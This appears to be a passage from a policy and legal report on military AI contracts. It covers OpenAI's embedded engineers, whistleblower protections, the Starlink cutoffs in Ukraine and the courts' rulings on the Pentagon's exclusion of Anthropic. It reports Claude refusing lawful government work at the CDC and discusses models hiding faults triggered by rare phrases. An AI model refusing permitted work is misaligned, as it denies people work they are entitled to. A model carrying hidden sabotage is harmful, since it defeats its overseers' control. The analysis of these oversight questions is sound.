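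| The supplier runs safeguards in a government cloud | The Department, usually at will; the supplier after a serious breach, as OpenAI says it could | The Department; the supplier has the technical means if it controls access, but may have a duty to keep working | The supplier, normally for money, if secrets do not prevent a trial | The Department; the supplier's cleared staff, as far as the contract allows |
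| A platform partner stands between | The Department can end its contract with the partner; the supplier can end only its own contract with the partner | The Department; whoever hosts the model, subject to its contract | The supplier can usually sue only the partner; the partner can sue the government | The Department; the partner as far as its contract allows; the supplier depends on the partner |

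## Embedded staff compared with contract clauses

OpenAI plans to have some of its cleared employees work alongside the people who use its model, where they might notice a breach long before a court heard about it. But an engineer could work beside a targeting officer and still have no right to tell OpenAI what the officer was doing. How useful the arrangement is therefore depends on what these employees are assigned to do and whom they may tell.

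### What the February amendment contains

The contract amendment of 27 February 2026, obtained by The Intercept, commits OpenAI to embedding engineers who help government employees install and use the system. The engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands and their service and theatre components. A combatant command is a headquarters that runs military operations in one region or of one type, as Central Command did in the war with Iran. The list is open-ended, so the engineers could also work elsewhere.

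These headquarters plan strikes and analyse intelligence, so the engineers could be close to the uses that OpenAI's red lines cover. The word "support" suggests that they would assist staff officers rather than fight. But the published wording doesn't distinguish between helping an officer summarise fuel reports and helping one rank targets.

The amendment's "System Oversight" section is blacked out. It might give OpenAI's staff a right to inspect records, or it might only name an official for them to call. Judging by the title alone, it could also be about the Department supervising OpenAI. The papers released for xAI and Google have no such section, but they do not include those companies' agreements for classified networks.

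### Four different jobs

An embedded employee might make the model work, watch for misuse, advise commanders or stop a forbidden use. Only the first of these jobs is well documented.

Under the amendment, engineers help government staff use the system, and OpenAI describes their work similarly. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes similar work. When the war with Iran began, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, brought data scientists and engineers into its operations centre for the first time. Operators brought them problems, and the specialists had 24 hours to build a first working version of a tool. They built about 33 apps in two weeks. One searched incoming State Department cables for news that might affect the command, such as a country restricting flights over its territory. The specialists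 came from the command's own analysis centre, not a supplier, so the Department can do at least some of this work itself.

There is less evidence on watching for misuse. In military usage, a person "in the loop" normally has to approve a step before it happens, but OpenAI does not claim that its safety researchers will do this. It says they will help improve its systems over time, but not whether they will work inside a command or at the company's offices. The published wording about engineers does not mention monitoring.

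Advice to commanders is partly documented. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies agreed in July 2025 to join the Department's tabletop exercises. An officer in a headquarters would surely ask the engineer at the next desk whether the model can tell a fuel truck from a missile launcher, but this is an inference from how offices work. Such advice could also expand the military's use of AI. Cambridge researcher Sophia Goodfriend read the contracts as showing engineers "working in lockstep" with the Department on surveillance and targeting.

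No published document gives embedded staff the power to stop a military use of AI. OpenAI mentions its personnel only as "additional assurance" that surveillance and autonomous weapons are impossible under its deal. An engineer could refuse to help with a project or ask the colleagues who run the classifiers to block it, but any power to block it would belong to those colleagues, and the contract might not let them use it.

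### What a person in the room can notice

An embedded engineer can learn facts that a classifier never receives. For example, an engineer who helped load the table of phone locations might have seen the data broker's name on the file and heard the analyst explain why the unit wanted it. The engineer might also notice if the analyst had the model write a tracking program and then ran it on another computer, where prompt logs would not record its use.

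Transportation Command moved its specialists into the operations centre for roughly this reason. Ryan Samuelson, its chief data and AI officer, told Vincent that they had worked in a different building and "would get an email or something". After the move, they could watch the screens and follow attacks as they happened. Samuelson wanted them to build tools faster, but working there would also help anyone looking for misuse.

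Engineers may also hear about a project before it starts, because the unit needs their help to build it. A classifier can't check anything until somebody sends a prompt, and a supplier can't sue over a breach that hasn't happened. At the planning stage, the unit can still change the project without anyone having to admit a mistake.

Many breaches would probably be accidental. A captain who wants to search purchased phone records may never have read OpenAI's contract. An engineer could explain that the contract prohibits tracking Americans and suggest removing their phones from the data first, and the captain might agree. Quiet corrections like this could prevent more breaches than lawsuits do, although nobody could count them.

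### Why embedded staff may not raise the alarm

Microsoft's work with Unit 8200 is the best available test of embedded staff, and the results were poor. The New Arab's *Israel stored mass surveillance of Palestinians on Microsoft's European servers* reports that Microsoft's engineers worked with the unit daily to customise the security settings of its cloud storage. The company told employees not to refer to the unit by name. Despite the engineers' daily contact with the unit, it took a newspaper investigation to uncover the breach.

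According to Arab News's summary of The Guardian's reporting, Microsoft's earlier review, which found no evidence of harm, relied on assurances from its staff in Israel. Executives later questioned those employees' loyalties. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure* quotes The Guardian as saying the executives feared some staff had concealed what they knew when the reviewers questioned them.

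That fear is not proof, because someone can configure storage for an intelligence unit without hearing any recordings. But whether the engineers hid the programme or never understood it, head office did not learn about it from their daily contact with the unit. The unit seems to have been better prepared than head office. Israeli military officials said it had expected Microsoft to act and had backed up its data beforehand, according to *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025).

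OpenAI's engineers would face similar pressures. They would work long shifts with officers whose decisions affect soldiers' lives, and after a few months they might think of the unit as their own team. Reporting a colleague is hard in any workplace, especially during a war.

Embedded staff would also depend on the Department for access, because it controls the building, the computer accounts and the security clearances. It can also restrict a secret programme to a short list of people. The Department's standard clause for contractors who accompany forces overseas lets it order the removal of anyone who interferes with the mission. If OpenAI's contract includes such a clause, a commander who was annoyed by an engineer's questions could probably ask for a replacement.

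Platform partners add another obstacle. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) notes that Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the military, and that it holds data from both brokers and military sensors. An OpenAI engineer who wanted to know where a set of records came from might need Palantir's help as well as the Department's.

There would also be too few engineers. Suppose OpenAI posted five people to each of ten headquarters. A headquarters that never closes runs 168 hours a week, and five people working 40 hours each cover 200, so usually only one would be on duty. Central Command struck hundreds of targets a day in Iran. One engineer could not follow that work, repair the software and also investigate the many false alarms a classifier would produce.

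Finally, OpenAI benefits when the Department uses more of its product. The company hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, two months after he left the Pentagon (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, said the move could raise concerns about conflicts of interest. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, complains more broadly that industry leaders now help test and oversee technology in which they have a financial stake.

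OpenAI has some commercial reason to catch misuse, because a surveillance scandal could drive away customers and employees. But that would happen mainly if the public found out, whereas annoying the Department could lose the company business immediately. Emil Michael told Vincent in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake, and by then the Department had nearly finished replacing Claude. If it dropped OpenAI in the same way, OpenAI's embedded engineers would leave too.

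### Where a cleared engineer can report

An engineer who suspects a breach can raise it with the unit's commander, a military lawyer or a cleared manager at OpenAI. If none of them acts, the main protection is a federal statute, section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code, which covers employees of defence contractors and subcontractors. It protects reports to:

- members of Congress and congressional committees;
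- an inspector general or the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress;
- the Department's contract managers;
- the Justice Department, other law enforcement agencies and the courts;
- a manager or colleague at the contractor whose job includes dealing with misconduct.

The company may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish an employee for such a report. An employee who is punished anyway has three years to complain to the Department's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The Department can then order the company to reinstate the employee with back pay. If the Department refuses or takes too long, the employee can sue the company.

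The statute is poorly suited to protecting staff who report breaches of red lines, though. It protects reports of illegality, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, and substantial dangers to public health or safety, and a use can break OpenAI's contract without involving any of these. An engineer might argue that the use was an abuse of authority, which the statute defines to include arbitrary conduct inconsistent with the "successful performance" of a contract, but few people would want to risk their career on that argument. The protection also depends on a defence contract, and the prototype deals of July 2025 were other transaction agreements, so a company's lawyers could dispute whether the statute applied at all.

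Another gap is that neither of two whistleblower laws guarantees that an engineer can go on working with the unit after making a report. One forbids a company to punish a whistleblower at an official's request, unless the official has authority to give the company a binding order and does so. The other forbids agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful report. An engineer could therefore keep both job and clearance but no longer be able to observe the programme.

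Section 4701 does not cover the staff of intelligence agencies' contractors when they report on an agency's activities. Under a 1998 law, those staff can instead take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. Because OpenAI says these agencies do not use its services, its engineers would mostly rely on section 4701. If an intelligence officer on loan to a combatant command misused the model, an engineer might be unsure which rules applied.

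None of these laws allows anyone to give classified information to people without clearances. The inspector general's hotline can receive reports over classified networks, but an engineer who gives classified documents to a newspaper risks prison. An engineer could therefore lawfully report a breach to the government, but OpenAI's uncleared executives might still learn too little about it to use the company's rights under the contract.

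### Evidence from similar posts

#### Military lawyers

Judge advocates are probably the closest comparison, because they too work beside commanders who might prefer to ignore the limits. Laura Dickinson (2009), a law professor, interviewed military lawyers who had served with troops and analysed their answers using research on how organisations get employees to follow rules. She concluded that these lawyers can help make battlefield decisions comply with international law, particularly when they work closely with operational staff, believe in the rules, answer to their own hierarchy, and can get violations punished.

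Interviews can show how a lawyer persuades a reluctant commander, but they are weaker evidence of how often it works. Lawyers may remember their successes better than their failures, and nobody can observe how the same commanders would have acted without them. *Almost divine power*, a 2021 essay by the geographer Craig Jones, raises a different doubt by arguing that the boundaries of the law are "not always helpful for navigating right from wrong", especially when the decision is whether to kill someone. A lawyer who approves every lawful strike is doing the job properly, but a supplier's red line is supposed to rule out some uses that the law allows.

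OpenAI's engineers would have some of the features Dickinson identified. They would be close to the work, and many may believe in the company's red lines. Their separate hierarchy is less useful than a judge advocate's, because secrecy can keep their managers from hearing about a problem. The engineers also can't have anyone punished. A commander who commits a war crime after ignoring a lawyer's warning may face a court-martial, but one who ignores an engineer's warning about the contract risks much less.

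Federal law also protects military lawyers by forbidding anyone in the Department to interfere with their independent legal advice to commanders. Hegseth still dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in 2025, and a contractor's engineer would have less protection than they had.

#### Pollution auditors in India

A large experiment tested whether it matters who pays a monitor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to choose and pay their own private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 factories. Half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for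 accuracy.

Auditors under the usual system tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and their more honest reporting led the plants they inspected to reduce their pollution.

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from pay and how much from the repeat measurements. The OpenAI engineer's position is also different from an auditor's, because the Department doesn't hire the engineer to write a favourable report. But the Department pays OpenAI and OpenAI pays the engineer, so the engineer still depends indirectly on the customer. The Gujarat auditors' reports could be checked against temperature readings and gas samples, and many auditors still reported what their customers wanted. It would be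 much easier for an engineer to slant a judgement about an analyst's intentions.

### Clauses and staff side by side

The table assumes an ordinary written limit and embedded staff with no special contractual rights.

| | Contract clause | Embedded staff |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | None by itself | Good for work the unit lets them join; none elsewhere |
| Speed | Months or years if the parties disagree | Minutes or days, and sometimes before the use begins |
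| Power to stop a use | The supplier may be able to end the contract, but the use may already be over | None documented; they can refuse to help, persuade the unit or alert colleagues |
| Independence | The wording is fixed, but the Department interprets it first | Weak, because they depend on the supplier for pay and the unit for access |
| Cost | Mainly lawyers' time and the bargaining needed to get it | Salaries, clearances and secure office space for every unit |
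| Durability | Until the contract ends or both sides amend it | Until the employee moves on, the Department removes them or it changes supplier |

Embedded staff can draw attention to a contract clause that might otherwise go unread, and the clause gives them something to rely on besides tact. They are most useful for honest mistakes, which a friendly conversation can fix, and least useful against a commander who intends to break the limit, because that commander can exclude them from discussions.

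### Writing the staff into the clause

A supplier could make up for some of these weaknesses by negotiating rights for its staff as well as limits on use. One model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations its own inspectors at American nuclear power plants. Its rules give a resident inspector "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular plant employees, subject to security and safety checks, and forbid the plant to warn workers that the inspector is coming. A similar clause in a military contract could let a cleared safety employee read the model's logs for a unit, see every alert and ask a named officer where a set of records came from. The Department would still have good reason to exclude some programmes from this access, but the clause could require it to record each exclusion and show the list to the congressional committees.

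The contract should also specify what the employee may report to the supplier. As with the cleared auditor, the supplier could receive a short unclassified notice while the inspector general and the congressional committees received the full account. OpenAI would then know enough to invoke the contract and perhaps to ask a cleared referee to investigate. The clause could also state that reporting a suspected breach of a red line is protected conduct even if the use was lawful. This would narrow the most awkward gap in section 4701 as far as an agreement between the two parties can.

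A clause protecting the employee from removal is harder to write. The Department must be able to send home anyone who mishandles secrets or endangers a mission. It could still agree to give written reasons to the supplier and the inspector general, and to accept a replacement within, say, two weeks. Without a deadline, removing the employee would be the easiest way to end the monitoring.

These rights would make the employee less welcome. Officers may speak less freely to an engineer who can report them to Congress, and the informal corrections that make embedded staff valuable depend on trust. It would therefore be better to have different people support the unit and monitor it. An engineer would help the unit, while a safety employee with no sales or adoption targets would check the records of several units and move to new ones every year or two. The engineer could still raise concerns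 privately.

Splitting the jobs would cost more, but the supplier need not provide all the staff. Toh and Mullins argue that the military mostly rents its AI and should rebuild its own ability to develop, maintain and oversee it, even if this is inefficient at first. Transportation Command has already shown that government specialists can build useful tools during a war. If these specialists built more of the tools, suppliers could send fewer engineers and more people who only check how the model is used.

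## Whether suppliers' limits endanger military operations: the Anthropic dispute

A supplier that can stop a forbidden use of its model might also stop a legitimate one, by mistake or on purpose, while soldiers are relying on it. The Department gave this danger as its reason for excluding Anthropic in March 2026. Two courts have since examined the decision and disagree about whether the danger was real enough to act on.

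### What the Department feared

Michael set out the Department's reasoning in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if the company thought someone had crossed a red line. He also warned that the model could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic fed it new data, and that a hostile company could hide biases in it.

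Suppose a headquarters uses Claude to sort radar reports during a missile attack. Anthropic could cause Claude to fail in three ways, each requiring different evidence to assess: by switching it off, by having hidden a fault in it before delivery, or by having trained it to be so cautious that it refuses to answer.

Anthropic had no connection to the installed copy of Claude, which it would have needed to switch the model off. The government gradually stopped arguing that it had one. On 17 March Michael swore it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in his second declaration, he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers had told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern".

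A hidden fault is harder to rule out. Nobody can read a language model's weights and list everything it will do, so a model could pass every test and still misbehave when given some rare phrase. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. The Department also decides when to install a new version, so it could keep the old Claude if it distrusted the next one. The Department's lawyers cited no evidence of tampering from its audit of the Anthropic technology already in use.

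The fear of a hidden fault doesn't justify the all-lawful-uses clause either. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever rights the contract gave the Department. If so, signing the clause would not have removed the danger, because a company willing to sabotage its own product would presumably also be willing to make a false promise.

Refusal is the most realistic danger because it requires no connection and no bad intent. Anthropic trains its models to decline some requests, and nobody can predict every case in which they will. The officer with the radar reports might phrase a question in a way the testers never tried. Reuters reported that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority of the Washington appeals court, called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that overconstrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

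But a model's refusals come from its training, and the two sides were arguing about a usage policy. Deleting the two red lines from the policy would not have changed the installed copy of Claude. To reduce refusals, the Department would have had to ask for a retrained model and test it on realistic prompts, as it had done once with Claude Gov.

### Three incidents

The Department's lawyers relied on three incidents to show that the danger was more than theoretical.

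By Michael's account of the December 2025 meeting, officials would have had to make a telephone call to get an exception to a red line. He therefore wrote in the memorandum that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The company denies demanding such a role.

Even by Michael's account, the call would have loosened the limit, since the use was forbidden without an exception. Anthropic also could not have stopped officers who went ahead without calling. But military staff are trained to follow rules, and a conscientious officer might wait for an answer while a missile was in the air. The risk of such a delay is a practical reason, besides the democratic one, to write exceptions into the contract beforehand.

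In the second incident, an Anthropic executive asked one of the Department's software contractors about Claude's part in an operation. The two courts described what seems to be the same event very differently. The D.C. Circuit described a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use, which left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform "as needed and intended". The California judge, Rita Lin, described a single remark whose purpose nobody had recorded. The government identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the operation.

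A commander has some reason to worry about such a remark. A supplier that doubts one operation might refuse to support the next, and the commander may not find out until it is too late to change the plan. But one second-hand question, followed by an assurance from the chief executive, is weak evidence that a company would interfere in a battle, and stronger evidence that the parties needed an agreed way to ask questions.

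Of the three episodes, only the one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved Claude refusing to do lawful government work. Lin found no sign that the agency thought Anthropic had restricted the model maliciously or even carelessly. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless gave weight to the fact that restrictions in Claude had stopped government users "on more than one occasion".

Both courts' arguments have merit. The refusals show that a supplier's caution can unintentionally obstruct legitimate work, and this would harm an army more than a health agency. But the refusals came from the commercial version of Claude, which the Department was not using for its classified work, and the remedy was to work with the supplier. Anthropic said that, apart from the dispute over usage limits, government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance, and the government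 offered no contrary evidence.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service from Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is a better example of what the Department fears. It became vital to Ukraine's army after Russia invaded in February 2022. SpaceX operates the network and can decide where it works, so it had a power over a live military service that Anthropic never had over Claude Gov.

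That September, Ukraine sent explosive drone boats towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast, and that the boats lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on. He said he had refused an emergency Ukrainian request to activate it as far as Sevastopol because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted Musk's account, and The Washington Post corrected its extract from the book.

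The corrected story is less alarming, because refusing to extend a service is different from cutting it off during an attack. But that difference didn't help the Ukrainians, who had believed the coverage was there. They needed to know where the service worked before they launched the boats, just as a military planner needs to know beforehand which requests a model will refuse.

A Reuters investigation in July 2025 described a more serious episode. According to three people familiar with the order, Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine in late September 2022, including areas of the Kherson region that Ukrainian troops were trying to retake. At least a hundred terminals reportedly lost service. Soldiers lost contact with one another, and an attempt to surround a Russian position at Beryslav stalled, though Ukraine later took the town. SpaceX called the report inaccurate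 but did not specify any errors.

SpaceX did openly limit one use of Starlink. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to restrict Ukraine's use of the service for controlling drones, because it had never meant Starlink to be used as a weapon. SpaceX backed this limit with its technical control of the service, and applied it during a war. By June 2023 the Department was buying Starlink service for Ukraine under its own contract, which gave the US government some say over the terms.

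If the concern is a repeat of Starlink, OpenAI's arrangement is the closest parallel, because OpenAI still runs part of the system after delivery. The Department signed with OpenAI on the day it moved to exclude Anthropic, so it accepted more technical dependence in return for a contract that permitted all lawful uses. That may have been sensible if the Department trusted OpenAI, but it is hard to explain as an effort to limit suppliers' control over military systems. President Trump's June directive against suppliers disabling military AI addressed that problem more directly.

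### From the ultimatum to the first rulings

Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had other suppliers who had never raised them. He did not say that Claude was insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

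Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. Hegseth could answer that a supplier can be both, if the military needs it but can't count on it. But that answer fits a dispute over terms better than a fear of sabotage, because nobody who expected Anthropic to sabotage its software would want to force the company to supply more of it.

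Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, the president ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on civilian work. He added that Anthropic would continue to serve the Department for up to six months.

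The formal process came afterwards. Michael finished his memorandum on the next business day, and Hegseth signed the designation the day after, relying on two statutes. The letters reached Anthropic on 4 March. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), the company did not receive one of the underlying determinations, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the designation. Michael sent his "very close" email the next day, 4 March. The government later cited these talks as proof that it had not punished Anthropic for its public statements, because it would otherwise have walked away. Lin instead thought officials had been willing to make a quiet deal once they had made a public example of the company. She found the email hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic, two days earlier, as a hostile party.

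Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under each statute go to a different court. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a court decides the case. It suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under one of the statutes. It did not require the Department to use Claude or stop it from lawfully changing suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and the court then paused the appeal at both sides' request.

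In Washington, Anthropic asked the appeals court to suspend the designation under the other statute. Three judges refused on 8 April. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the Department's AI supply during a war, according to the order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The court agreed to hear the case quickly, but in the meantime, as MeriTalk explained, the surviving designation kept the Department's contractors from using Claude on defence contracts.

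### Two statutes, two records

In the final rulings, Lin held on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, and the D.C. Circuit held on 25 September, by two votes to one, that the Department had acted reasonably. Neither court was reviewing the other's decision, and they applied different laws.

| | California judgment | Washington appeals ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of title 10, dating from 2010 | Section 4713 of title 41, dating from 2018 |
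| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Warning to the supplier | Not in the statute, but the Constitution required it here | Required beforehand, unless national security makes the matter urgent |
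| Evidence the court stressed | Anthropic had no access to installed models; officials complained about its public statements | Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude; users had met refusals; the parties had disagreed about one operation |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

The older statute is much more favorable to Anthropic. Congress passed it to keep enemies from slipping faulty or malicious components into military systems. The Department's 2012 instructions referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin held that a company that states its terms openly does not become an adversary by insisting on them.

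She also found that the Department had skipped steps the law required. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his six identical notices to congressional committees contained no such discussion. The Department's rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said that a reorganisation had moved the job to his office, but nobody had changed the rule. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

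Section 4713 is broader. It does not mention adversaries, and the D.C. Circuit's majority gave its verbs their plainest dictionary meanings. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. The question was then "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*" it does so. On this reading, the statute covers a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks, because the company controls the model's operation and denies those tasks to the user.

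Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that under the majority's definition a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits the Department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, makes the same objection. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own explanations of the law support the opposite reading.

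Henderson's argument is stronger. Every major supplier trains its models to refuse something, so the majority's definition would cover OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic, and the Department could choose which of them to exclude. A law about supply-chain attacks would then give it a general power to discipline suppliers. The majority can fairly reply that Congress wrote "any person" when it could have written "any adversary", as it had eight years earlier, but that phrase determines who can pose the risk and does not make a published contract term a form of manipulation.

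The courts also had different records. Lin considered sworn evidence about how Anthropic delivers its models, as well as Michael's email of 4 March. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the Department had reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June. Anthropic challenged that decision too, so the D.C. Circuit was reviewing both decisions. These differences partly explain why the two courts disagreed on fair procedure. Lin found that the government had acted without giving Anthropic a chance to correct the misunderstanding about access. The appeals court was satisfied that the Department had promptly given its reasons and then heard the company's objections.

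Much of the remaining difference between the two courts comes from how much they deferred to the government. Judges generally hesitate to second-guess the government on national security, and the D.C. Circuit said that its assessments in this area called for more deference than usual. Lin accepted the principle but thought there was nothing to defer to, because the government had offered no concrete reason to suspect that Anthropic would sabotage anything. When she asked at a hearing whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer was reluctant to give a yes or no answer.

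The rulings conflict less on the facts than the headlines suggest. The D.C. Circuit's summary of its reasons does not rely on any finding that Anthropic could access the Department's networks. So Anthropic probably never could have shut Claude down in battle, though the Department may still have had a reasonable worry about refusals. The main disagreement is over whether that worry justified treating an American company as a security risk when the Department could have bought something else.

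### What the courts left undecided

Neither court decided whether a supplier can enforce a usage limit against the Department. Anthropic had not accused anyone of breaking its policy, so no judge had to decide what "mass surveillance" covers, whether the terms bound the Department through its platform partners, or what Anthropic could recover for a breach. Lin assumed that the Department may choose its own suppliers. Under her ruling, a supplier may argue publicly for its red lines without being punished, but it has no right to a contract containing them.

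The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it riskier for suppliers to ask for limits. The Department may treat the all-lawful-uses clause as essential and exclude a supplier that rejects it, at least under section 4713. Exclusion goes further than an ordinary refusal to buy, which ends one relationship, because it also removes the supplier from other companies' defence work. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, pressed this distinction in May, telling the judges that the Department could simply not buy a model that failed to meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Government.

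After both rulings, civilian agencies could use Claude, and defence contractors could use it for business unrelated to the Department. Michael was right when he wrote on 3 September that Anthropic was still a designated risk, because Lin's ruling had never covered the second designation. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) nevertheless presented this as a contradiction of her judgment. Many contractors may not bother to distinguish Department work from other business. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider removing Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

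The outcomes of both cases could still change. After the August judgment, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required. The court had not answered by 20 November. Morse predicts that it will grant the request, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but a split panel and a conflicting judgment in California also improve Anthropic's chances.

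### How much the Department needed Claude

A supplier's limits can endanger operations only if the military cannot easily use something else. This was partly the case in February, when Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Department's classified networks. Hegseth banned Claude but wanted the Department to keep using it for six more months. The war with Iran began almost immediately afterward, and reports of Claude's role in identifying targets suggest that the Department kept using it in the war after the president's order.

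Anthropic pointed to this contradiction when it asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay. If the Department believed that a hostile company might disable Claude in combat, it took a remarkable risk by using the model in a war. The Department could reply that removing Claude overnight would have been even riskier, and that a careful buyer would phase it out. That reply is reasonable, but it implies that the daily danger from Anthropic was fairly low.

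The Department then reduced its dependence on Anthropic. OpenAI had already signed, and on 1 May the Department announced its classified-network agreements with eight companies. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's xAI all had leading models, which was enough to take away most of Anthropic's bargaining power. Some of the other companies were not direct substitutes for Claude. Oracle and Amazon matter chiefly for their data centres, Nvidia is best known for its chips, and Reflection had not yet released a model to the public.

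Replacing Claude still took longer than planned. In early March the Department's chief information officer gave units 180 days, until the beginning of September, to remove Anthropic's products. In September Michael estimated that the move was about 90% complete, and he expected it to finish by October. He had a reason to make the change sound easy, including in Maven, where he said it had finished long before. To replace a model in a system like that, staff have to rewrite the prompts, repeat the tests and learn where the new model makes mistakes.

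So the Department was exposed to its supplier for roughly seven months. Anthropic had promised to keep Claude available during that time, and the installed copies would have worked without its help. The Department would have been in a much weaker position if Anthropic had hosted the model itself and wanted to leave. Michael himself concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, which suggests a better protection than a ban on red lines. If a headquarters keeps two tested models from different companies, an officer who meets a refusal from one can turn to the other within seconds. A second model also protects against a data-centre failure or a faulty update, which no contract clause can prevent.

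The government also still needed Anthropic. In April the company showed officials Mythos, a new model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and Amodei talked with senior White House officials about working together. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency had begun using the model. The agency is part of the Department, which was then telling the appeals court that Anthropic's products were too risky for its systems.

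Even so, the Department had far more leverage than its supplier. It lost some months and the use of a model it admired. Anthropic told Lin that if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers linked to the Department, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company asking what the designation meant for them. Google signed its classified agreement in April, while the injunction and the surviving designation were both in force, and accepted a clause that gives it no veto over lawful operations.
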